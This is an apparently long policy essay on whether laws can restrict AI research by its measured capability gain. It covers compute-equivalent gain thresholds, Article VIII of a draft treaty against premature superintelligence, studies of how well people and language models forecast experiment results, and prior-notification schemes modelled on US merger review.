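# Research rules based on measured capability gain when the gain cannot be known in advance

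## What an effect-based research rule is, and why its answer comes late

An effect-based research rule prohibits research based on the result it produces, regardless of its topic, method or purpose. In AI, the relevant result is a gain in capability. An experiment breaks the rule if it produces a method that improves performance by more than a set amount using the same computing power. Some researchers who want governments to halt or slow AI development have proposed restrictions that use this idea. Under such a rule, a researcher often can't tell whether an experiment is lawful until after running it.

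### Why a halt on training reaches research

Plans for a halt usually start with compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an agreement on this basis. It aims to keep anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to do it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP (1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval for runs between 1e22 and 1e24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted.

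Capability can keep rising under a ceiling on compute, because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, after one year a run at the ceiling would match what used to take 3e24 FLOP, roughly the compute that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The chip rules would also become less effective. The draft lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. To keep capability at the same level, that allowance would have to shrink to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then be monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it could work.

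They also worry about sudden drops in the compute needed. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. That is around two years of progress in one step, and another such step could come with little warning. Approaches outside deep learning might need far less compute still. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think it necessary anyway.

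Some evidence counts against the steady threefold decline, at least for small machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that most well-known innovations gave modest gains when tested on small language models. It estimates that two changes whose benefit grows with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute, and that progress at low compute has been far slower than the usual figures imply. The models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the findings about large scale rest on extrapolation. If these findings are right, a handful of chips does not become dangerous as fast as the arithmetic above suggests. The worry about runs near the ceiling remains, since the paper finds the biggest gains in large runs.

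Chip controls also miss many of the experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a survey of the innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 1e21 FLOP in total. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. So anyone who wants the halt to last has to restrict the research itself and define which research the restriction covers.

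### Compute-equivalent gain

The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the baseline method would need to match the new method's result. For example, if a model trained with a new method at 1e21 FLOP reaches a benchmark score that the baseline method needs 1.6e21 FLOP to reach, the gain is 1.6.

1.6e21 ÷ 1e21 = 1.6

The gain is 1.6x. If the rule sets its threshold at 1.5x (also an illustrative figure), the experiment is a *crossing*, meaning its measured gain exceeds the threshold. Gundlach and colleagues write the same relation using a function f, where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the baseline with compute C. Here C is 1.6e21 and f(C) is 1.6.

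This experiment falls below every compute limit in the draft agreement. It is a tenth of the size at which reporting begins, and under the draft's assumptions 16 H100s would finish it in under a day. A 1.5x gain is not unusual, since a field that improves threefold a year achieves it in a little over four months. Most of the individual changes Gundlach and colleagues measured gave less than 2x, and some gave almost nothing, so a threshold of 1.5x is above the gain from routine tuning and well below the gain from a change like the transformer.

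The measured gain depends on what the researcher compares and at which scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was 7.9x with an easy performance target and 29x with a harder one. A working rule would have to fix the baseline, the benchmark, the scale and the way of measuring. Suppose from here on that the parties have settled all of these. There is still a problem of timing, which better measurement cannot remove.

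### The text of Article VIII

Article VIII is the part of the draft agreement that restricts research. Its paragraph 1(a) covers improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI that "would significantly increase model capabilities" toward superintelligence, or would "dramatically reduce" the compute that developers need for such systems. Both phrases describe effects, and neither gives a number. The second describes a compute-equivalent gain without using the term, but it does not establish whether a 1.6x gain would count as dramatic.

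The word "would" is also ambiguous. It could refer to a forecast made before an experiment or to the result measured afterward. A researcher who honestly expected 1.1x and measured 1.6x may have done restricted research on the second reading but not on the first. Scher and colleagues use broader wording in the commentary, where they want the prohibition to cover all research that "might" make AIs more efficient to train. That would include nearly any experiment with a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training).

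The rest of the article mixes its criteria. It restricts some research by topic (advances in making AI chips) and some by a criterion closer to purpose (training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds). It exempts work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, only where that work does not advance general cognitive capabilities, so the exemption also depends on an effect. A drug-discovery team could lose its exemption after the fact if its training method turns out to work on general-purpose models.

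An earlier treaty version, *Article VIII* on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter. Its wording covers far more work and leaves less room for dispute. It restricts any change to frontier methods that "would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use". Because it omits the words "significantly" and "dramatically", the threshold is in effect 1.0x, and a 2% improvement counts. It does not exempt applications, and it restricts all research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning by topic alone.

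Both versions allow some restricted research. The November 2025 draft divides it into two categories. Governments must monitor *controlled* research and open it to international review. They must not conduct, fund, teach or publish *prohibited* research ("Banned" in the earlier version), and must prevent everyone in their jurisdiction from conducting it. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, decides which research belongs in each category. It answers researchers' questions about the boundary and can propose to move it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body above the division can move the boundary immediately for thirty days. After that, the change needs the approval of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. The division is one model of a *reviewing body*, the national or international authority that receives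 notices, reports and results.

Paragraph 1(a) would become a rule with a 1.5x threshold if this division replaced its adverbs with a number. The authors did supply figures for training runs, measured in FLOP. They would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. Research has no equally convenient proxy. A list of approved techniques for mid-sized runs partly serves as one, but compute is a poor guide because half the innovations in the survey needed so little of it.

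### The state of play in late 2026

News coverage up to early December 2026 turned up no effect-based research rule in force in any country or under any international agreement, though one may still exist. The reported measures are of other kinds. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments to safety practices. In mid-November, the United States and nine partners announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A mechanism for Washington and Beijing to notify each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational.

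The politics do not currently favour a treaty. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that President Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Representative Yassamin Ansari, however, wants Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence.

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has made a small halt of its own by moving the start of pre-training for its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged that it will offset part of the delay. Article VIII would prevent research from offsetting a halt in this way on a larger scale. Amodei also asked for a federal law requiring a risk assessment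 before each new model training run, as well as outside testing. OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, which would cap systems without restricting individual experiments.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to giving measured capability a legal role. Under one of its tentative options, companies would have to devote minimum shares of their compute to outside customers (say, 70%) and to safety work (say, 25%), and the government would adjust those shares as it measured frontier capability. The government would measure the frontier as a whole, so no single experiment would become illegal because of its result. Auditors would not have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because companies would publish nearly all code and outputs from the safety share.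 This publication requirement would be hard to combine with Article VIII, under which publishing prohibited research is itself a violation.

### Why define research by its effect

Lawmakers have other ways to define dangerous work, and Scher and colleagues collect precedents for several of them. The AI versions in the last column are illustrative.

| The rule turns on | Precedent | An AI version might prohibit |
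|---|---|---|
| Topic | US Atomic Energy Act, 1946: data on making or using atomic weapons is restricted by default | All research on optimizers |
| Purpose | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons: no use of lasers designed to blind | Research meant to raise general capability |
| Method | Asilomar guidelines, 1975: no cloning of DNA from highly pathogenic organisms | Training with a named technique |
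| Effect | Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974: no underground nuclear test above 150 kilotons | Any experiment with a gain above 1.5x |

A researcher can check a project's topic, purpose and method before starting, but can measure its capability gain only afterward. Limits on the yield of nuclear tests are similar, since inspectors can measure the yield only after the explosion, but a bomb's designers at least aim for a particular yield. Someone trying out a new optimizer has no such target.

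Effect-based rules are attractive because they cover methods nobody has thought of. A list of forbidden techniques written before the transformer was invented would hardly have included it. Categories also go out of date quickly. According to a footnote to the book-site *Article VIII*, AlphaGo, a state-of-the-art system in 2016, does not fit cleanly into the current division of AI work into pre-training, post-training and inference. Rules based on purpose miss discoveries that people make by accident. Scher and colleagues observe that the laser protocol does not address someone who accidentally builds a blinding weapon, and they want an agreement that also prevents accidental superintelligence.

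An effect-based rule also spares harmless work, in principle. Gundlach and colleagues found negligible differences between the common learning-rate schedules (plans for how fast a model adjusts during training), so a ban on studying them would stop a lot of research while preventing very little capability gain. A rule with a 1.5x threshold would still allow those experiments, along with medical projects that don't raise general capability. A numerical threshold also avoids disputes about what "significantly" means.

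An effect-based rule spares a harmless experiment only once its result is known, and until then the researcher bears the legal risk. Cautious researchers will drop projects that would have shown a gain of only 1.05x. Supporters of a halt may not mind. Scher expects criminal penalties to cut total effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls this figure speculative. But much of that reduction would then come from fear of prosecution rather than from the threshold itself, and that fear deters lawful and unlawful projects alike.

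A threshold for each experiment also lets small gains accumulate. Three lawful improvements of 1.4x would multiply to 2.7x if they combined perfectly. In practice they combine less well, which narrows this loophole but doesn't close it. Gundlach and colleagues got 7.9x from a set of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7x.

Lawyers raise the more basic objection that a definition based on outcome takes effect too late. How strong this objection is depends on what the researcher knows and when.

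### Plan, run, result, disclosure

At the *plan* stage, the researcher knows the method, the baseline and the compute budget, but can only guess at the gain, say 1.1x. Nobody has learned anything yet, so the law could still prevent everything. But it would have to act on a forecast before the experiment, and Scher himself calls the downstream effects of research inherently difficult to predict.

During the *run*, the researcher can compare the new method's partial results with the baseline's at the same point and may begin to suspect a large gain. But an early lead can fade, and a method that starts slowly can overtake the baseline near the end. Stopping at this stage saves some compute and leaves the final measurement undone, but the researcher may still suspect a large gain.

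The measured gain is 1.6x, so the experiment is a crossing, and it is a *surprise crossing* because the researcher had forecast 1.1x. Once the result is known, a court or a reviewing body can apply the threshold with full confidence, but it cannot undo the discovery. Destroying the trained model would achieve little, because the valuable part is the method, which remains in the code, the logs and the memory of everyone who saw the curve. Anyone who knows the method can repeat a run of 1e21 FLOP on a small cluster.

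*Disclosure* comes last, whether through a paper, a code release, a talk or a conversation with a colleague at another laboratory. By then the researcher knows the gain but most of the world does not, so the law has a second chance to act, this time by preventing the method from spreading. This is a smaller aim than preventing the method from being created, for which the law can rely only on the forecast of the gain.

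## How well researchers can predict a gain before running the experiment

Whether the law can act before an experiment depends on how well anyone can forecast the gain. Four recent studies tested forecasts that people or language models made without knowing the result of an AI experiment. The forecasters had to pick the better of two ideas, say whether a change would help or hurt, rank a batch of proposals, or predict the score itself. A rule with a 1.5x threshold depends on the probability that a particular experiment will gain more than 1.5x. None of the studies measured that probability, so their implications for the rule have to be inferred.

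### Choosing the better of two ideas

Only one of the four studies collected forecasts from human experts. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety training, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks. Twenty-five researchers in natural-language processing judged 45 pairs on topics they knew. Five of them judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs. Counting only the expert who proved most accurate on each topic raised that to 60%. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a paper-search tool was right for 64.4%.

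Those percentages amount to 22, 27 and 29 pairs out of 45. Someone tossing a coin would get between 16 and 29 right about 19 times in 20, so the experts may well have some skill that this test was too small to detect. Nine minutes with a summary is also far less time than a researcher spends on their own project. The fine-tuned system was tested on the full set of 1,585 pairs, which gives firmer evidence, and it was right 77% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, which could not have been in its training data. Models without the fine-tuning did no better than chance, though the team marked an answer wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

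This evidence mostly counts against a threshold rule. The reviewing body has to compare a new method with a fixed baseline, and knowing that idea A beats idea B doesn't show whether either one gains 1.5x. The pairs also come from published papers, which mostly leave out ideas that failed. But if five specialists reading about two methods in their own field can't reliably tell which one won, it would be odd for a law to assume they can predict the size of the gain.

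### Forecasting the size of a change

Three papers from October 2026 come closer, because their forecasters had to give numbers. All the forecasters were language models, so the results apply to human researchers only by analogy.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight old contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to working solutions, which produced 269 usable results. The researchers asked for an improvement in half of the changes and a plausible-looking mistake in the other half. Five models then read the task, the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score.

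The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, had an R² of 0.49, meaning that its predictions and the real outcomes shared about half their variation. (An R² of 1 means a perfect linear relation, and 0 means none.) The worst, Kimi K3, had an R² of 0.13. Predicting whether a change would raise or lower the score was easier. Opus 5.5 was right for 82% of the changes and Kimi K3 for 69%, while guessing would be right for about half. The team did not compare the score predictions with a simple rule such as "assume nothing changes", so it's hard to say how much of the 0.49 reflects real insight.

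Accuracy also varied a lot by task. Opus 5.5 reached 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. In one of the dog-breed experiments, GPT-6 Astra had to suggest a change that would hurt the score, and it proposed much stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple. Opus 5.5 predicted a large drop, but the score rose by one standard deviation of the outcomes on that task. Similarly, 27% of the changes that Kimi K3 designed to make results worse improved them.

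All five models underestimated large changes. When the real improvement was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. Yet raising its forecasts would not have helped, because they were already slightly too extreme. When it predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged only about 0.8, a figure obtained by dividing the published R² by the slope of the fitted line (0.49 ÷ 0.61).

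Both statements can be true because they describe different groups of experiments. An unusually large result is generally due partly to factors the forecaster couldn't see, so anyone who selects the largest results afterward will find that the forecasts were too low. An effect-based rule makes the same kind of selection when it singles out the crossings, and even an honest, well-calibrated forecaster will usually have guessed low on those. Anyone testing a laboratory's forecasts for honesty has to allow for this.

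The Kaggle experiments were limited to 15 minutes each, and the team ran each change only once, so part of every measured difference in score may be noise. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) dealt with noise more carefully in *TasteVal*, a benchmark of research judgement in which a model or a human expert designs a series of experiments on one problem and a separate coding agent runs them. For the forecasting test, they took 1,173 of these experiments from four tasks. The forecaster read an experiment's description, along with the earlier experiments in the series and their scores, and predicted its validation score (the score on data held back from training).

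Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the typical change from one experiment to the next in the same series. On that scale, repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.561. They also reran 24 experiments nine times each with fresh random seeds (the numbers that set a run's random starting point) and estimated from the variation that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, so their forecasts still miss by roughly two-fifths of a typical change. A curve fitted to the trend projects that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030, but the fit assumes that they will eventually reach that minimum error.

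This is real skill, and it beats two sensible baselines. It still falls short of what the rule needs, more because of the kind of experiments tested than because of the error rate. Each forecaster could see at least two scored experiments from the same series, so it was predicting the next result in work already under way. The experiments were also mostly conventional. When Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by novelty, it found tuned recipes, new combinations of known parts and some modified parts, but no submission with a component missing from the literature. The transformer was a much bigger departure than anything in this sample. Surprises of that size are the main reason for having an effect-based rule, and these tests don't show whether anyone would predict one.

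### What records of past experiments add

A forecaster who has seen many similar experiments does much better. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records from nine research setups, covering training small language models, later fine-tuning, and running finished models. The experiments took about 172,000 H100 hours. A language model had to predict the gain of a proposed change over a fixed reference. The rule would use the same kind of quantity, although the team measured it in benchmark points or similar units, not in compute.

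The main comparison tested Claude Opus 5 with and without past records from the same setup. The team scored how well the predicted order of the changes matched the real order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Records raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77 across five setups. Two standard statistical methods that used the same records did worse than the language model in every setup. Records from other setups helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test. In one setup the team tried 13 language models, and the weakest with records beat the strongest without them.

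A reviewing body could afford to make its own forecasts, since 16 forecasts cost about $6 and a typical experiment cost about $127. But the laboratories hold the records that improve forecasts. Unless they share them, a researcher's forecast will usually be better than the reviewing body's, and the reviewing body will have to rely on the party it is supposed to check. If they do share them, the archive would also be useful to anyone looking for a crossing. When Wang and colleagues used forecasts to choose three experiments out of 16, records from the same setup cut the gain lost from overlooking the best candidate by an average of 58%. In their ethics statement, they accept that better prediction could speed up capability development. A government enforcing a halt might reasonably restrict the archive itself.

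Ranking experiments is also easier than forecasting whether their gains will cross a threshold. A forecaster could rank 100 experiments perfectly but underestimate every gain, and so miss every one that crosses the threshold. Wang and colleagues also report that, for a language model with 100 million parameters, records cut the average forecasting error from 0.029 to 0.020 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text (lower is better).

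An error of 0.020 matters because small differences in a model's loss (its prediction error) correspond to large differences in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that loss falls very slowly as compute rises, roughly as compute to the power of −0.05 at the low end of published estimates. On that curve, a method that lowers the loss by 2% has the same effect as using about 1.5 times the compute.

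(1 ÷ 0.98)^(1 ÷ 0.05) = 0.98^(−20) ≈ 1.5

A change that lowers the loss by as little as 2% could therefore cross the threshold. If the reference model scored 1 bit per byte and followed the same curve (both illustrative assumptions), an average forecast error of 0.020 would be as large as that reduction. The average includes changes that did serious damage as well as those that helped, so the error on promising ideas may be smaller. But random variation between training runs limits how far it could shrink. When Wang and colleagues trained the unchanged reference model with three different seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.005, equivalent to a difference of about 11% in compute under the same assumptions.

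Records can also lead to wrong predictions. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a recent optimizer. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, so the simplest statistical method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the target setup already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse by 0.036. Claude Opus 5, with no records, predicted it would make the model worse by 0.035. It could consider what the setup already contained, whereas the statistical method mainly matched the change to similar ones elsewhere.

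### Why small experiments mislead

Researchers often forecast the result of a large experiment by running a small one first, which often takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), the survey of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 mentioned earlier, catalogs 36 pre-training innovations. Half of them would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required has doubled each year.

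A pilot run doesn't solve the timing problem, because a pilot that gains 1.6x has already crossed the limit. If the pilot stays within the limit, at 1.1x for example, its result may still be a poor guide to the full-scale run, since a method's gain can change with model size and the amount of data.

Some gains grow with scale, and one of the clearest cases is the gain from better dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. Influential advice from 2020 favoured larger models, but in 2022 the team behind a model called Chinchilla showed that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two recipes perform about equally well at the scales the 2020 team tested, but that the newer recipe's advantage grows at larger scales, reaching about 3.7x at 2023 levels of compute. A researcher who tried it in a small pilot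 would have measured almost no gain and could honestly have forecast 1.0x for the large run.

Switching from LSTMs to transformers also produced larger gains at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the compute developers were using in 2017 and estimated a gain of about 77x. Most of the other changes gave about the same gain at every scale they tested. So a small pilot often predicts the gain at larger scales fairly well, but it did not for the two changes that mattered most.

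Other gains shrink as models get larger. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the long-standing default, on models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They extensively tuned every optimizer, including AdamW. The best newer optimizers were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. A curve fitted to the results predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Yet for a model of a given size, the advantage of several newer optimizers grew with the amount of training data. A forecaster who knows only that the next run will be bigger, and not whether the model or the training data will grow, therefore can't tell whether the gain will grow or shrink.

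Qiu and colleagues dispute the decline. An optimizer's best settings, such as the size of each update, change as the model grows. The researchers derived rules for adjusting these settings and found that Muon and two similar optimizers stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong adjustments, the advantage quickly disappeared. They suspect that poor settings on the larger models explain much of the disagreement among published results. Those results also include an earlier report that Muon is consistently twice as fast as AdamW on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

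Three teams measured gains of 2x, 1.4x and 1.1x for the same optimizer on models with a little over a billion parameters. Only the first figure is above a 1.5x threshold. Wen, Hall and colleagues attribute many of the higher claims to weak baselines. They found that changing one setting in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its speed on a small model. An agreed baseline and tuning procedure would remove some of this spread. But competent teams disagreed this much even after seeing the results, so forecasts made beforehand are unlikely to be precise enough to separate 1.4x from 1.6x.

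Scher cites two senior industry practitioners, Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who observe that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale poorly. He thinks this helps enforcement, because confirming such an idea requires a larger and more visible cluster. It helps an effect-based rule less. If the rule measures the gain at the scale of the experiment, a method like the Chinchilla correction counts as harmless until someone tries it in a large run. If the rule measures the gain at some larger reference scale, both the researcher and the reviewing body must extrapolate to know whether the small experiment was lawful.

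A halt could also change the pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding that past progress favoured large scales, but suggests that developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they were expanding their compute the whole time. If that is right, researchers working under a compute ceiling would start looking for methods that pay off in small runs, and they might find more of them than the historical record suggests. Nobody has tested this, but it means that a forecaster who has learned from the records of 2017 to 2026 could be badly out of date a few years into a halt.

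### A thousand planned experiments

This example, whose starting numbers are all invented, shows what an imperfect forecast could do for a reviewing body. Laboratories plan 1,000 experiments in a year, 20 of which will gain more than 1.5x. A forecaster, who could be the researcher, a reviewer or a language model, looks at each plan beforehand and flags those that seem unusually likely to exceed 1.5x. The forecaster flags 70% of the experiments that will exceed it and, by mistake, 15% of those that won't.

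Crossings flagged: 0.70 × 20 = 14

Crossings missed: 20 − 14 = 6

Other experiments flagged: 0.15 × 980 = 147

Total flagged: 14 + 147 = 161

| | Will cross | Will not cross | Total | Share that crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 147 | 161 | 8.7% |
| Not flagged | 6 | 833 | 839 | 0.7% |
| All experiments | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2.0% |

The last column is the first column divided by the third, which gives 14 ÷ 161 = 8.7% for flagged experiments and 6 ÷ 839 = 0.7% for the rest.

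The forecast is useful. A reviewing body that picked 161 experiments at random would expect to catch about 3 crossings (161 × 0.02). With the forecast, it catches 14 from the same number of experiments, and a flagged experiment is about 12 times as likely to cross as an unflagged one.

A flagged experiment is still very unlikely to cross. Lawful experiments are so much more common that the forecaster flags more than ten of them for each crossing it catches. For half the flags to be right, with the same 14 crossings caught, the forecaster could wrongly flag only 14 of the 980 lawful experiments, or 1.4% instead of 15%. The share of flags that are right also depends heavily on how rare crossings are. If only 5 of the 1,000 experiments crossed, 2.3% of the same forecaster's flags would be right, and if 100 crossed, 34% would be. None of the studies above estimates the true share of experiments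 that cross.

The 70% and 15% are also invented, but they are plausible. If forecasts and real gains both follow a bell curve, and the reviewing body flags the 161 experiments with the highest forecasts, a forecaster with an R² of 0.36 would catch about 14 of the 20 crossings. GPT-6 Astra had a similar R² of 0.38 on the Kaggle tasks. A forecaster with Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 would catch 16 or 17, and one with Kimi K3's 0.13 would catch about 9. These figures may overstate how well the forecasters would do. Half of the Kaggle changes were meant to worsen performance, which probably made the outcomes easier to tell apart, and real research may produce a few gains far larger than a bell curve would allow for.

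The same calculation shows why a flag has to mean "unusually risky" rather than "expected to cross". With an R² of 0.36, a well-calibrated forecaster's best guess would exceed 1.5x for fewer than one of the thousand experiments. If the law acted only on plans whose authors expected a crossing, it would almost never act, and nearly all 20 crossings would be surprises. In the worked examples from here on, a flag therefore counts as a forecast of a crossing, and the six crossings without a flag are the surprise crossings.

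The reviewing body could catch more of those six by flagging more plans, but the number it would have to flag rises steeply. On the bell-curve assumption, with the same R² of 0.36, it would have to flag about 460 of the 1,000 experiments to catch 19 of the 20 crossings.

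## Prior notification and waiting periods

Under prior notification, a researcher describes a planned experiment to a reviewing body, waits for a set period, and starts only if the body hasn't stopped it. Because the review happens before the experiment runs, a successful objection prevents anyone from discovering the method.

US merger law is a well-documented model of prior notification. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice of a large merger before completing it. According to the agencies' *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies used to complete mergers before the agencies had time to study them. Courts then often could not undo a completed merger, even when the agencies could show that it was illegal. A discovery is harder to undo than a merger, so the argument for advance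 review applies at least as strongly to research. It is less clear that an advance review would give reviewers enough information to act on.

### From filing to decision

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes a notice procedure, but for large training runs rather than research experiments. The procedure differs from merger review at nearly every step.

| Step | US merger review | Draft agreement, training runs above 1e22 FLOP |
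|---|---|---|
| Who files | Usually both buyer and seller | The government with jurisdiction over the run |
| Contents | Data on the deal, the companies and their industry | All training code, all training data and an estimate of the compute |
| Wait | Usually 30 days, longer if the agency requests more information | No fixed period |
| Silence | The companies may go ahead | The run may not start |
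| Reviewer's powers | Request information; ask a court to block the deal | Refuse the run or require changes |
| Challenge | A court hears the case; an internal petition covers burdensome requests | No procedure for developers in Article IV |

For research, the laboratory would have to file the notice, since its government won't know what the researchers are planning. A second filing from whoever operates the chips would help expose false notices. Under the draft, inspectors could require operators of clusters above 16 H100s to declare their workloads, then compare those declarations with the laboratory's notice. Notices for work on smaller clusters could not be checked this way.

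The notice would need to describe the new method, the baseline, the scale and the compute budget, and give the researcher's estimate of the gain. It would also have to allow for changes of plan, or every adjustment would restart the wait. Under the draft, the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the developer reports them when making them.

A thirty-day wait, though short for a merger, is long for an experiment. A run of 1e21 FLOP, like the one that gained 1.6x, takes about 18 hours on 16 H100s. Researchers use the results of each experiment to choose the next, so ten such runs in a row would require about a week of computing and 300 days of waiting. A laboratory could file a single notice for the whole series, but it would then have to forecast the results of experiments it hasn't designed yet.

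If the agencies take no action during the wait, the merging companies may proceed, but under the U.S. Code the agencies can still bring a case later, whether or not they acted during the wait. If a research law copied this rule, a researcher who filed and heard nothing could start the run but would still be liable if it produced a gain of 1.6x. Legislators would have to decide separately whether filing gives the researcher any protection.

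The draft agreement instead bars a run until inspectors representing the United States and China approve it in writing, and either side can withhold approval. An understaffed or hostile inspectorate could therefore stop a run by doing nothing. But the draft allows a presumption of approval for activities that its technical body considers safe, such as medical technology.

The law would also have to set the level of risk at which the reviewing body can refuse a plan. If it tolerated a 1% chance of a crossing, for instance, then in the example of 1,000 planned experiments the average flagged plan, at 8.7%, would fail and the average unflagged plan, at 0.7%, would pass. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the body could refuse almost none of the flagged plans. Shifting the burden of proof to the laboratory would change little, because the laboratory could reply that its plan is 91% likely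 to stay below the threshold.

Regulators of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors require applicants to demonstrate safety. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes these systems as models for approving AI development. But those applicants can demonstrate safety by testing the product, whereas a research plan can be tested conclusively only by running the experiment that the law might prohibit.

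Merger investigators have an easier job because they can use the waiting period to collect facts. If they need more, they issue a *second request* for documents, which usually extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied. Reviewers of a research plan could use extra time to read the code and consult records of similar experiments, but this would give them only a better forecast of the capability gain.

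For most flagged plans, approval with conditions makes more sense than refusal. The reviewing body could require a smaller team, a secure facility or an inspector who sees the results as they arrive. Such plans would resemble the draft's category of controlled research, which governments monitor but don't ban. If the gain turned out to be 1.6x, fewer people would know how to reproduce it.

A laboratory that receives a refusal needs somewhere to challenge it. The merger agencies can't permanently block a deal on their own, so the companies get a hearing before a judge. Companies can also petition a senior official not involved in the case if a second request is too burdensome. Mark and Scher expect an approval system for AI to raise few due-process problems in the United States, but they advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They are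 more concerned that Congress would have to pass a new law, and that agencies would then make rules too slowly to keep up with AI. Even a fast appeal would be hard to decide because neither side could prove its forecast without running the experiment.

### Deciding which experiments need a notice

A rule that requires notice of every experiment that will gain more than 1.5x is circular. Notification is supposed to help because researchers can't reliably foresee which experiments will cross that threshold, yet only those who foresee a crossing would have to file. A researcher who honestly expects a gain of 1.1x would not file, even if the measured gain turned out to be 1.6x. In the example of 1,000 experiments, the reviewing body would receive almost no notices, and nearly all 20 experiments that cross the threshold would go ahead.

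The filing trigger has to be either a fact that the researcher knows in advance or a numerical probability of crossing the capability threshold. A phrase such as "reasonably anticipated" is too ambiguous. It covers hardly any plans if it means that a competent researcher would expect a crossing, and almost all plans if it means that a competent researcher couldn't rule one out.

A probability trigger might require notice whenever the researcher puts the chance of crossing the capability threshold at 5% or more (an illustrative figure). This would cover risky plans without requiring anyone to predict that they will cross it. But nobody else can check what the researcher believes, so a researcher could avoid a month's delay by writing 4%.

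The reviewing body could check a large laboratory's estimates against its results. Suppose a laboratory gave each of 100 unrelated experiments a 1% chance of crossing the capability threshold, and five crossed it. If the estimates were right, five or more crossings would occur less than once in 200 such sets of experiments. A start-up that runs ten experiments a year would have too few results for this test.

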